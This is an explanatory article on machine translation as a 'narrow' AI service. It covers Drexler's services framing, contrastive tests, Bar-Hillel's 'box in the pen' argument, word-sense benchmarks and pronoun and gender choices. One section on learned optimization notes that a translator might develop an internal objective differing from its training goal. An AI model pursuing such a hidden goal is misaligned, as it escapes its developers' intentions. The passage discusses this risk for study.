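# Machine translation: a narrow AI service that needs broad knowledge of the world

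## What is a narrow AI service, and why is translation the usual example?

Machine translation (MT) is the use of computers to translate text or speech from one language (the source) into another (the target). Research on it began around 1950, and it is now one of the most familiar uses of AI. In debates about AI safety, it is a common example of a narrow service, meaning an AI system that its makers offer for one kind of task, with a fixed kind of input and output. A user enters a paragraph in Czech, the system returns it in German, and the task is finished.

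A correct translation can depend on world knowledge, meaning facts about things, people and customs that are not part of a language's vocabulary or grammar. A system that only translates may therefore need to know a great deal.

### Four generations of translators

The earliest systems were rule-based programs that applied dictionaries and grammars linguists had written by hand. Statistical systems, which spread from about 1990, estimated which words and phrases correspond by counting them in parallel text (texts paired with their translations). Neural systems, dominant from the mid-2010s, replaced the counting with a single neural network that learns from parallel text to produce the whole translation. Since about 2023, general language models, which are large networks trained to predict text of all kinds, have taken over much of the work, and translation is only one of their abilities.

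The generations of translation system overlap. Researchers compare their systems each year at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), and the 2026 programme, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026), has an entry built from dictionaries and hand-written rules in the same poster session as systems that combine several language models. Among the newer systems, a dedicated translation system is a model trained only to translate, usually on parallel text, while a translation specialist is a general language model trained further, mainly on translation. Specialists are common. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) counted 36 submissions to the 2025 competition, most of which used language models, usually after this kind of further training.

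### A translator as a probability distribution

One formula covers both the neural systems and the general language models. Call the source text x and a candidate translation y, where y is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on. The model gives every candidate a probability:

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

In words, the probability of the whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the source text and the tokens before it. *Why Self-Attention?* (2018), a comparison of network designs, therefore classes neural translators as conditional language models. They predict the next token as any language model does, but their predictions also depend on the source text. When a general language model translates, its prompt, which contains the source text and an instruction to translate it, takes the place of x.

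A model translating "the timing is uncertain" into German might, with invented numbers, give "das" a probability of 0.7 as the first word, then "Timing" 0.4, "ist" 0.9 and "unsicher" 0.5. The probability of the whole sentence is the product, 0.126. Without the prefix "un-", the German would mean "the timing is certain". The first three probabilities are the same, but if the model gives "sicher" only 0.02, the product falls to about 0.005. The correct sentence is then 25 times as probable as the wrong one.

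The program still has to choose a translation from the distribution. It may sample tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, or it may use beam search, which extends a handful of the most probable partial translations token by token. Current systems add more elaborate selection. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write and refine a pool of candidates for each passage. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs, and the system keeps the winner of this round robin.

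### The contrastive test

The "unsicher" pair comes from *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* (Sennrich, 2016), which brought the contrastive test to translation. The tester takes a correct human translation, called the reference, and changes one detail to make it wrong. The model passes if it gives the reference a higher probability than the altered version. Its accuracy is the share of pairs it passes, so random guessing would score about 50%. If a test includes several wrong versions of one reference, the model passes only if it gives the reference the highest probability.

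Sennrich made about 97,000 pairs of correct and incorrect translations from 22,191 English–German sentences, using a program that inserted five kinds of error: an article of the wrong gender, a verb in the wrong number, the wrong particle on a separable verb, a reversed negation, or two swapped letters in a name. Three systems trained for the study scored similarly on BLEU, a standard measure that counts word sequences shared with a reference, but they differed more clearly on the pairs. When more than fifteen words stood between subject and verb, one system ranked the right verb form higher in 90.7% of cases, against 85.2% and 82.3% for the two that wrote their output letter by letter. The top-ranked system from that year's competition reached 98.7% on articles but 92.7% on pairs where the wrong version had lost a negation. Sennrich put the upper limit for humans on those negation pairs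 at 98.5%.

One subset of 2,520 pairs tests the German word "sie", which can mean "she" or "they" depending on the verb. Changing the verb's number leaves good German with a different meaning, so a model cannot pass by preferring fluent text and must use the English source. The best system passed 90% of these pairs. A test of world knowledge instead offers two versions that are both good German and both possible translations of the English words, so that only a fact about the world decides between them. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued from such a case in 1960.

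Passing the test is limited evidence of how well a model translates. *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (2018) stresses that the model translates nothing during the test. It receives the reference's earlier words as context, whereas in real use it builds on its own earlier words and might well produce a third version. In an example from Sennrich's data, one model rated a German sentence about the footballer Robert Lewandowski as more probable with a wrong plural verb, yet it translated the same English sentence correctly. The reference had an unusual word order, with the subject at the end. The model's scores (based on the negative logarithm of the probability, so lower means more probable) were 0.551 for the reference and 0.507 for the faulty variant, both much less probable than the model's own translation, which scored 0.046.

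This is a general weakness of human-written references. *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (2021) reports that a model often scores a correct human translation below an incorrect machine translation just because the human picked a less common word. The paper also builds pairs from machine-written translations, which are closer to what a model would produce.

Testers also cannot run a contrastive test on a commercial service that returns only text, because they need the model's probabilities, as *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) notes. The alternative is a challenge set, a small collection of difficult sentences whose translations human judges mark right or wrong. The same review describes one with 108 English–French sentences. Contrastive accuracy is therefore good evidence of which distinctions a model registers, but weaker evidence of how often its users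 encounter the error.

### Services, agents and learned optimizers

Much of the safety debate about narrow systems goes back to Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his conference talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) described a service as something a system does, in bounded time and with bounded resources, that somebody supposedly wants. He described an agent as a system that is best thought of as directed toward goals, and that plans and interacts with the world. He granted that the boundary is not sharp, and he counted a self-driving car as both a provider of a service and an agent.

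The technical report that followed, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), proposed "comprehensive AI services", in which general machine intelligence would arrive as a growing collection of services, including one that develops new services. Nobody would need to build a single self-improving agent with its own goals. This made narrowness a safety question, because the proposal offers protection only if systems for bounded tasks remain bounded as they grow more capable. Translation was Drexler's leading example of a system that could have complete knowledge of the world without being an agent.

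The third term concerns how a system works internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies to find ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is itself an optimizer, because it searches for network settings that perform well. The resulting network usually has only a set of well-tuned learned responses. If it also runs a search of its own, it is a learned optimizer, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer. The concern is that its internal objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

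A system's behaviour alone does not show whether it is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well, though only its designer did any searching. In translation, beam search and the round robin of Wu and colleagues are searches that engineers wrote and placed around a model, so they do not make the model itself a learned optimizer. A network would be one if it generated alternative translations within its own computation and ranked them by some internal objective, but its output might look exactly the same as that of a network that did not. Hubinger and colleagues concede that it would be hard to tell whether a given model is an optimizer, because there is no precise general definition of one and the means of interpreting neural networks are limited.

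A translator could thus be used as a service and be built as a learned optimizer, yet not act as an agent in the world. Calling it a service doesn't settle whether it is a learned optimizer or whether it is an agent.

### Three things "narrow" can mean

People who call translation narrow tend to mean different things. Drexler emphasises its form, describing a translator as a mathematical function from one character string to another. Carbonell, a computer scientist who testified to the US House of Representatives in 2018, contrasted doing one narrow, difficult task very well with doing many tasks reasonably well. *Recital 53* of the EU AI Act focuses on consequences, listing the translation of initial documents among preparatory tasks whose output has very little influence on the assessment that follows. This classification is based on the translation's role in a larger procedure and would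 apply whether the translator was crude or brilliant.

Three properties of the system and its work are worth keeping apart:

- **Fixed format.** The input and the output are always of the same kind.
- **Low instance variation.** Instance variation is how much the inputs of one task differ in the knowledge and steps they require.
- **Low task diversity.** Task diversity is how many different kinds of task developers train the system for, or users put it to.

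| System | Format | Instance variation | Task diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Fixed: text in one language in, text in another out | High | Low |
| Spam filtering | Fixed: message in, "spam" or "not spam" out | Fairly low | Low |
| General assistant | Loose: the request sets the form of the answer | High | High |

A spam filter can ignore most of what a message says, even though email can be about anything. It only has to choose a single label, and it can do so largely from a limited set of cues, such as the sender, the links and some typical phrases. A translator has to decide what every phrase means, including one that depends on a rule of cricket or a family quarrel two pages earlier.

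The competition texts show how widely the inputs range. The event's main task was once called the news translation task, but WMT (2026) now describes its goal as testing systems across a wide range of languages, domains, genres and modalities. For the 2025 edition, Kocmi and colleagues gathered opinion articles, threads from the social network Mastodon, and 30- to 50-second clips from YouTube videos that included lectures, interviews and sports. The literary texts were two chapters of an amateur story posted online that April and two Japanese short stories from 1938 and 1942. Varied texts are not necessarily difficult ones. The literary texts turned out to be the easiest to translate, and the speech clips were the hardest, probably because the automatic transcripts contained errors.

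General assistants differ from translators in the last column of the table. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes a sister competition that tested language models on translation and four other types of problem: linguistic reasoning, open-ended writing, summarising across languages and judging the output of other models.

Two entries in the table are open to challenge. The first is format, which is becoming less fixed. The 2025 organisers supplied audio and screenshots along with text, and the 2026 programme includes one system that translates from video and others that follow instructions about how to translate. The second is instance variation, because its rating depends on how much detail is considered. Hubinger and colleagues admit this difficulty in their own notion of an "instance", since an environment can keep the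 same broad features while its details change completely. Described broadly, every translation is the same job of carrying a meaning from one language to another. Translation counts as wide only when the details are considered, because a chemistry manual and a joke call for different knowledge and perhaps different steps.

None of this matters much for a spam filter, which is narrow in every column. Translation has a fixed format and a single task, but its inputs may touch on anything. This matters because arguments for narrow services depend on different columns. Drexler bases his case for safety on the bounded task and treats broad knowledge as harmless in itself. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that separate AI services might make learned optimizers less likely because such services would keep training restricted, and they expect highly varied inputs to favour internal search. Translation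 therefore fits Drexler's argument well, but it is doubtful that it fits theirs. A bounded task may be enough to keep a system bounded, whatever it has to know. If it isn't, the variety of the texts could lead the model to develop the kind of internal goal-directed search that the service design was meant to avoid.

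## Why does choosing the right word take knowledge of the world?

Many words have several meanings, and another language often has a different word for each. A translator has to work out which meaning the writer intended, and this may depend on a fact the text doesn't state. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, thought this problem would always keep computers from translating as well as qualified people.

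Bar-Hillel, one of the field's pioneers, recalled in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) that in June 1952 he had probably been the only person in the world spending more than half his working time on machine translation. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on it full-time. Many of them still hoped for translation that was both fully automatic and of high quality, which Bar-Hillel believed was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". He gave his reasons in an appendix.

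### "The box was in the pen"

In that appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), a boy called John is looking for his toy box. He finally finds it. "The box was in the pen", the story continues, and John is very happy. Bar-Hillel assumed for simplicity that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Every competent reader picks the enclosure, but he claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do so. His argument has six steps:

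1. The two meanings of "pen" need different words in practically any target language.
2. Readers choose the enclosure because they know the usual sizes of things. A toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen.
3. The surrounding words do not state this fact, so a program that has only those words to go on cannot choose reliably.
4. Computers lack such facts, and supplying them would take a universal encyclopedia, which nobody could provide.
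5. Sentences of this kind occur at least occasionally.
6. Fully automatic translation therefore cannot match the work of a qualified human translator.

Bar-Hillel pointed out that the difficulty arises before translation begins, when the program has to understand the English. It would fail in the same way if it had to answer a question about where the box was.

Bar-Hillel aimed the step about surrounding words at Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped to start the field. Weaver had suggested that anyone who can see enough words on either side of an ambiguous word can decide its meaning. Bar-Hillel agreed that this holds for intelligent readers, for whom the author wrote the text. They combine the extra words with what they already know, which a program without that knowledge cannot do.

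In his example, a program translates "pen" into French as *plume*, the writing tool, whenever a related word such as "inkstand" is nearby. It will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong. The two sentences contain the same words, so any method that ignores word order has to translate "pen" the same way in both.

Specialist glossaries, which list the usual translation of each term in one subject, have a related weakness. In chemistry papers, a Russian word may have the same English equivalent almost every time. When it means something else, the program still inserts the usual word, producing a sentence that makes sense but is false. Bar-Hillel feared that a human editor checking the output would have no chance of noticing the error.

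He also warned that partial success is easy to overrate. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible combinations of word meanings. If a program settles the meaning of sixteen words and leaves three possible meanings for each of the other four, only about eighty combinations remain. But those four words are the difficult ones, so the program has done less of the work than the reduction suggests.

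### The choice as a calculation

Probability shows where the knowledge comes in. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that English texts mention writing pens 50 times as often as enclosures. Before the reader sees the rest of the sentence, the odds are then 50 to 1 against the enclosure. Suppose also that a writer is 1,000 times as likely to put "the box was in the" before "pen" when the pen is an enclosure. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio:

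odds for the enclosure = (1 ÷ 50) × 1,000 = 20

The odds are now 20 to 1 in favour of the enclosure, a probability of about 95%. The ratio of 1,000 is high because boxes do not fit into writing pens. A program that had learned only a loose association between boxes and playpens might use a ratio of 10. Its odds would be 10 ÷ 50, or 5 to 1 in favour of the writing pen, so it would choose the more common meaning.

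Bar-Hillel objected to letting a machine choose "on purely frequential reasons", even where the frequencies are reliable, because readers miss the mistakes in a smooth translation. Choosing by frequency alone would mean stopping at the 1 ÷ 50 in the calculation. Using frequency does no harm when strong enough evidence from the sentence can outweigh it.

Bar-Hillel mentioned in passing that the passage about John might come from a fairy tale or a dream, in which a box could well be inside a writing pen. The same calculation covers this case. For a reader who knows that the passage comes from such a source, the ratio might fall from 1,000 to near 1, and the writing pen would again be the better choice.

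### The encyclopedia and its critics

When Bar-Hillel presented the example to colleagues, they first asked why nobody could simply give the machine the missing knowledge. He called the idea "utterly chimerical", mainly because people know infinitely many facts, in a certain sense. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them rather than storing them all in memory. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might one day make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them in the same circumstances as a person.

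Yorick Wilks, a British computer scientist, asked in a paper titled *“Knowledge” in Language Understanding* how much knowledge was necessary. In the 1970s he developed preference semantics, which needs much less knowledge than an encyclopedia contains. Each meaning of a word comes with a few expectations. Drinking, for example, normally involves a living drinker and a liquid. The program picks the reading that satisfies the most expectations. A rule that "in" prefers a roomy container would lead the program to read the "pen" holding John's box as a playpen. But the same rule would make it misread "The ink was in the pen" unless it also knew what each kind of pen can hold.

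Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, wrote that by 1995 everyone in the field accepted the need for world knowledge, at least for unrestricted text. Macklovitch, a Canadian translation researcher, thought the core of the argument was inference. In the pen example, the reader has to know the sizes and also reason that if one thing is inside another, it is normally the smaller of the two. Programs that could reason like this existed only for toy domains.

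Macklovitch distinguished two readings of Bar-Hillel's argument. On the broad reading, no machine will ever translate as well as a person. On the narrow reading, a single sentence the machine cannot resolve means a human has to check the output, so the process is not fully automatic. He considered the narrow version logically impeccable. But it proves less than it seems to, because human translators also make mistakes. Bar-Hillel's standard was explicitly the average work of a qualified translator, not perfection. A machine that sometimes misread "pen" could meet that standard if its errors were rare enough, and Bar-Hillel admitted he had no idea how often such sentences occur.

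Sergei Nirenburg, who was building translation systems around a hand-made model of the world, challenged a different part of the argument. In *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation* (1996), he agreed that a complete database of world knowledge was unattainable but held that an incomplete one, even with errors, was still useful. This is a good reply to the point about infinity, because a translation system needs only the facts that settle the meaning of the text it is translating, and missing a few of them leads to a few mistakes.

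Nirenburg doubted that statistical methods would be enough for translation, because he thought language was too open-ended for them. But he also noted that the best chess programs used little knowledge of strategy and still beat programs that used more, and he wondered how much harder translation would be than chess.

### Which step fails

Bar-Hillel's argument fails at the step about the encyclopedia. He assumed that people would have to supply a computer with facts, but neural systems acquire knowledge from text during training. Although few writers state that toy boxes are larger than writing pens, many write about toys in playpens, ink in pens and pens in pockets, and a model that learns to predict such sentences has to reflect what fits into what. Weaver was therefore partly right, because the words around millions of other uses of "pen" can help settle the meaning of this one, even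 though the words around it are not enough.

The knowledge also does not have to be a separate component that the program consults. Older systems treated choosing a word's meaning as a separate task, with its own dictionaries and labelled examples. Navigli observes in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* that language models have blurred the line between this task and general language understanding.

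However a translation system is built, it still has to treat a box in a playpen as much more plausible than a box in a writing pen, or it will get the sentence wrong. Experiments are needed to find out whether training on text teaches this and, if so, how much text it takes.

### A common-sense test for translators

*The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study that dates from 2020 and takes its title from Bar-Hillel's sentence, tested neural translators for this knowledge. It used 600 pairs of short Chinese sentences. The two sentences in each pair share an ambiguity that common sense resolves differently in each. For instance, *gongguan* means "attack" when troops do it to an enemy building, and "research" when it takes two years and solves a technical problem. Each sentence comes with a correct English translation and a wrong one that uses the other meaning, which makes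 1,200 contrastive tests.

The ambiguity is in a word in 200 of the pairs and in the grammar in the other 400, as in a phrase that could mean either "repair the legs of the table" or "the leg that repairs the table". The researchers also sorted the items by the kind of knowledge they require. About a quarter depend on the properties of objects, as Bar-Hillel's example does, and another quarter on how things behave. For *CRoW* (2023), a later benchmark, annotators wrote down the specific piece of common sense that each wrong translation from Chinese violates.

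He and colleagues trained two systems on 9 million pairs of Chinese and English sentences from the news. One was a Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, and it picked the correct translation in 60.1% of cases. The other, an older type of network, did so in 55.5%, where guessing would give 50%. On the ambiguous words alone, the Transformer scored 56.5%.

These results are even weaker than they look. A system that always translated *gongguan* as "attack" would get one sentence right and one wrong in every pair, so it would score 50% with no common sense. The Transformer got exactly one sentence right in 69% of the pairs. Together with its overall accuracy, this implies that it got both right in about 26% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

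The Transformer's accuracy did rise as the researchers increased the training material from 1 million to 9 million sentence pairs, with no sign of levelling off. General language models of the time also did better on a related test. In 1,124 of the 1,200 cases, a reader can reject the wrong translation without seeing the Chinese, because the English makes no sense. BERT-large, an early language model from Google, gave the sensible English version the higher score in 71.2% of these cases, and in 81.8% of those that depend on an ambiguous word. He et al. caution that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, since the procedures differ. Still, BERT's result shows that a model can learn some of this knowledge without any parallel text.

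Two annotators then examined the Transformer's translations of the test sentences. They classified 71.6% of the errors as failures of common sense, which is unsurprising because the sentences were chosen to provoke such errors. One error resembles Bar-Hillel's example of the chairs. The Chinese text mentions children from three kindergartens in a park, with six children playing in total. The Transformer wrote that there were three kindergarten children and a total of six. A reader can tell that this is probably wrong by comparing the two numbers.

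Language models have since translated the same sentences, but the way researchers scored them makes progress hard to measure. *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared four models, including DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and DeepSeek-V3, which does not. Automatic metrics showed no significant difference between them. In one case R1's translation was probably the better of the two but scored lower, because the metrics measure similarity to a reference translation. These metrics don't count how many ambiguities a model resolves, so their scores can't be compared with the 60.1% from 2020.

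Individual examples are more encouraging. In *How Well Do Large Reasoning Models Translate?* (2025), R1 correctly translated a Chinese figure of speech for leaving a secure job to start a private business, writing that many people had "ventured into business" in the 1990s. One good translation doesn't show how often R1 succeeds, and it is unclear how much the written reasoning contributes. On another set of texts in the same study, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 produced an average of 403 tokens per translation, against 32 for the ordinary model GPT-4o, and scored about the same. Reasoning may help more with harder material. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on semantically complex and specialised texts, especially long ones.

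### Rare meanings

A second line of research has tested whether systems choose the right meaning in translations they write themselves. For *DIBIMT*, Campolungo, Martelli and colleagues (2022) collected about 600 short English sentences, each with one ambiguous word, such as "He poured a shot of whiskey". For each sentence, professional translators listed good and bad translations of that word in five languages. In Italian, *goccio* (a drop) is a good translation of "shot" here, and *sparo* (a gunshot) is a bad one. A program then checks which list the system's choice is on. Accuracy is the share of matches that are good, so translations on neither list do not count.

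The seven systems in the first round averaged 32.5%. DeepL, a commercial translation service, led with 60.7%, and Google Translate scored 20.1%. In *DIBIMT*, Martelli, Perrella and colleagues (2024) later expanded the benchmark to 667 sentences and eight languages, and tested 22 systems, including general language models. The table shows some of their results. The rare-meaning score gives more weight to sentences that use a word in a less common sense, so a word used in its fifth most common sense, for example, counts five times as much as one used in its most common sense.

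| System | Type | Accuracy | Rare-meaning score | Matched neither list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General language model | 71.1% | 64.4% | 25.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | General language model | 69.8% | 60.4% | 36.6% |
| DeepL | Commercial translation service | 65.7% | 54.7% | 15.3% |
| Tower-7B | Translation specialist | 60.6% | 49.6% | 42.8% |
| NLLB-200 (3.3 billion parameters) | Dedicated translation system | 57.8% | 48.1% | 33.4% |
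| Google Translate | Commercial translation service | 56.9% | 48.2% | 15.6% |

Much of Google's apparent rise from 20.1% to 56.9% comes from the scoring. Annotators reviewed many of the translations that had matched neither list, found that most were correct, and added the words to the appropriate list. In the expanded benchmark, this step alone raised Google's accuracy from 33.9% to 56.9%. The last column is therefore a reason for caution about the others. GPT-4's score covers only three-quarters of its translations, and many of the rest may be correct. Its translations also date from November 2023, so 71.1% is a historical figure and provides little evidence about current models.

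Average accuracy was 34.5 points lower for words used in a sense ranked beyond ninth in frequency than for words used in their most common sense. When a system chose the wrong meaning, that meaning was more common than the correct one in 76% of cases, and was the word's most common meaning in 51%. Martelli and colleagues suggest that models rely on frequency when they are uncertain. The same thing happens in the pen calculation when the evidence from the sentence is too weak to overcome odds of 50 to 1.

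General language models may have an advantage here because they learn from a wider range of text. *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Iyer, Chen and Birch, 2023) gives the example "The horse had a blaze between its eyes". In Chinese, DeepL translated "blaze" as a flame, while BLOOMZ, an openly available language model, correctly translated it as a white line. On the 2022 sentences, BLOOMZ beat DeepL in Spanish, by 68.6% to 63.9%, and in Chinese, by 66.6% to 58.4%. But knowing what a word refers to does not help much if the model is weak in the target language. In Italian, which BLOOMZ's developers had not deliberately included in its training, it reached only 49.3% against DeepL's 65.5%.

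It is less certain how much of this is world knowledge in Bar-Hillel's sense. The word "whiskey" makes a drink far more likely than a gunshot, so a system could get that sentence right from word associations, without knowing what fits in a glass. Associations can also mislead, as they do with the inkstand. *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks* (2020) compared translation systems' errors with the words that tend to appear near each meaning in their training data. According to Campolungo and colleagues, it showed that the systems absorb such associations and make mistakes because of them. The paired sentences of He and colleagues are a better test of common sense, because a system that always chooses the same meaning fails half of them. Some of these can still be solved by association, since words like "leg" and "table" often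 occur together.

### Recent results with language models

Work from 2026 suggests that language models have become good at choosing meanings when the context is clear. *Aynaz* (2026) describes a program that uses small language models, running on the user's own computer, to explain words in a document. It explained words with several meanings in the right sense in 91 of 93 cases. It also got both meanings right in 131 of 135 pairs in which the same word has different meanings in two fields. These results are far better than the Transformer's 26% in 2020, but the task is easier in one respect. A biology paper and an economics paper differ in almost all of their vocabulary, whereas the Chinese sentence pairs may differ in just a few words. The program also explained the words instead of translating them.

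Rare and subtle meanings remain harder. *Inspicio* (2026) reviews tests in which models had to identify the meaning of a word in context, without translating it. GPT-4o, released in 2024, came close to systems built for the task but trailed expert human annotators. Larger models did better, but even the strongest made mistakes on rare meanings.

A translator must also be able to set aside its usual knowledge, as a reader of Bar-Hillel's fairy tale would. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) tested this by giving models a new meaning for a word and then having them translate Mandarin sentences that contained it. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers compared each translation with two reference translations that differed only in that word. On average, the models' translations were closer to the reference with the new meaning than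 to the one with the familiar meaning, in both main experiments and for every way of presenting the new meaning.

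## Why do pronouns and gender force the translator to infer unstated facts?

A reader can understand the English word "doctor" without knowing whether the doctor is a man or a woman, so the word is not ambiguous in the way "pen" is. But Spanish has *doctor* for a man and *doctora* for a woman, and the translator has to write one of them. The translation then depends on a fact that the English writer may have left out on purpose or never thought about.

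Every language has distinctions its speakers can hardly avoid making, and these differ from language to language. German has three words for "it" (*er*, *sie* and *es*), and the choice depends on the grammatical gender of the noun the pronoun stands for. French has *ils* and *elles* for "they". Russian has a familiar "you" and a polite one, and its past-tense verbs mark gender, so "I said" has one form for a man and another for a woman. Turkish uses one pronoun, *o*, for both "he" and "she", so a translator into English usually has to pick one. The WMT26 programme from Machine Translate lists a study of "male default" in Turkish-to-English translation.

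Japanese speakers often leave out the subject. Terry Winograd (1974) noted in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that the Japanese for "I bought fish" has no explicit subject unless the speaker adds a phrase for it. An English translator has to supply one, such as "I", "we" or "she". Even trained readers can disagree about what is missing. For *To Drop or Not to Drop?* (2024), two linguistics graduate students restored omitted words in Japanese sentences, and where their answers differed, they had to agree on the most plausible one.

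Similar choices arise without any pronoun. In the same lectures, Winograd compared a fish bought "by the cook" with a fish bought "by the river". The English sentences have the same structure, but Japanese requires one construction for a buyer and another for a place, so a translator has to know that rivers don't buy things.

### The councilmen and the women

Winograd had already given the best-known example of the problem in his doctoral work at MIT, where he wrote a program that discussed toy blocks in English. In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971), city councilmen refuse to give some women a permit for a demonstration. One version of the sentence ends "because they feared violence" and the other "because they advocated revolution". Winograd presented the pair as a problem of translation into a language like French, which has to mark the gender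 of "they":

- *Les conseillers municipaux ont refusé aux femmes l'autorisation de manifester parce qu'**ils** craignaient la violence.*
- *Les conseillers municipaux ont refusé aux femmes l'autorisation de manifester parce qu'**elles** prônaient la révolution.*

*Conseillers* is masculine and *femmes* is feminine. French grammar permits either *ils* or *elles* in both sentences, so the translator has to work out who feared violence and who wanted a revolution. Officials might refuse a permit because they fear violence. The applicants are more likely than the officials to want a revolution, and the officials might refuse them a permit for that reason. If a program uses *ils* for the people who wanted a revolution, the French is still fluent, but it says that the councilmen wanted one.

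How much the translator has to understand depends on the target language. German uses *sie* for any "they", so a German version can leave readers to work out who "they" are, as the English does. It also depends on the nouns. The version Winograd published in 1972 has "demonstrators" instead of "women". A French translator would normally call them *manifestants*, which is masculine like *conseillers*, so *ils* would be correct whoever "they" were.

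*Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* describes how two commercial services handled 37 pairs of this kind in January 2020. For a version with "women demonstrators", Google Translate and DeepL both wrote *elles* in both sentences, so in the sentence where the councilmen feared violence, the translations had the women fearing it. DeepL got both sentences right in four pairs and both wrong in one. In the other 32 it used the same pronoun twice, so one sentence was right and the other wrong. Overall, it got 40 of the 74 sentences right (54%), but both sentences right in only 11% of the pairs.

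### Where the missing fact can be found

Some of these choices need no knowledge of the world, and others cannot be settled from the text. The table gives an example of each.

| What settles the choice | English text | Choice in the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation" | Spanish *doctora*: if "her" meant the nurse, English would have "herself" |
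| An earlier sentence | A sentence about a bat, then "It could get tangled in your hair" | German *sie*, because *Fledermaus* (bat) is feminine |
| World knowledge | A trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large | German *sie* for the trophy (*Trophäe*), not *er* for the suitcase (*Koffer*) |
| Nothing | The nurse in the sentence about the doctor | Spanish *enfermero* or *enfermera* |

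The bat's grammatical gender comes from the German word, not the animal's sex, so the translator has to keep track of the nouns it has already chosen. If it had called the trophy a *Pokal*, which is masculine like *Koffer*, the pronoun would be *er* whether the trophy was too large or the suitcase too small, and the translator wouldn't need knowledge about sizes to choose it.

The example with the doctor and the nurse comes from Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. It contains one person whose sex the reader can work out and another whose sex the reader cannot. For the nurse, a system can only fall back on how common each possibility is. Let s stand for the person's sex. The probability of a translation y, given the source text x, is then an average over the possibilities:

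p(y | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) × p(y | x, s)

If the text contains a clear clue, p(s | x) should be near 0 or 1. Without one, it should reflect how often nurses in texts like this are men or women. Suppose 90% are women. A program that always outputs the more probable form will write *enfermera* every time, which will be right in 90% of cases but wrong for every male nurse. Sampling the two forms in proportion to their probabilities would translate some male nurses correctly, but it would assign the male form at random, so the error rate would rise from 10% to 18% (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9).

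Better guessing can't solve this problem, but a good service can ask the user, as a human translator would ask a client, or show both forms. Stanovsky and colleagues mention that Google Translate had recently begun to let users choose between gendered translations in some cases. Showing complete alternatives works for a short sentence but not for a long document. A document about ten people of unknown sex would need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions, whereas ten questions would settle them all. Sometimes the service can use a neutral word, such as the German *Pflegekraft* (roughly "care worker") for a nurse. A chat assistant can easily ask, but a service that only takes in one text and returns another can't, so it has to guess.

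### Pronouns that depend on an earlier sentence

Many translation systems used to translate documents one sentence at a time. When a pronoun referred to a noun in the previous sentence, these systems had no evidence for choosing the right translation. ContraPro, the test set introduced in *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation*, measures how much difference the missing context makes. It has 12,000 examples from film and television subtitles in which English "it" becomes German *er*, *sie* or *es*, with 4,000 examples of each. In 80% of them, the noun is in an earlier sentence. The test is contrastive and pairs each correct translation with two wrong versions, so random guessing would score about 33%.

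A system that saw only the current sentence scored 44%. It was right in 85% of the cases that needed *es*, but in only 31% of those that needed *sie* and 17% of those that needed *er*. This pattern comes from its training data, where *es* made up about 70% of the three pronouns used to translate "it", partly because *es* is also used in phrases like "it is raining". The best system with access to the previous sentence scored 60%, with 87% for *es*, 48% for *sie* and 45% for *er*. The BLEU score on the same 12,000 sentences rose only from 19.4 to 20.1, since a pronoun is just one word of the sentence.

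The best system's accuracy rose from 58% when the noun was one sentence back to 75% when it was more than three sentences back, even though the system could see only one sentence of context. The researchers traced the improvement to the mix of pronouns. In the most distant group, *es* is correct in 331 of 442 cases, so a program that always answered *es* would also score 75% there, but only 27% for nouns one sentence back.

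The systems could also get a pronoun right by copying it from the previous German sentence. In one example, the dialogue mentions a door, then continues with "It won't open" and "Is it locked?" For the last sentence, the noun *Tür* is two sentences back, outside the context, but the German sentence in between already has *sie*. The system can correctly repeat that pronoun without identifying the noun, and a human translator might do the same.

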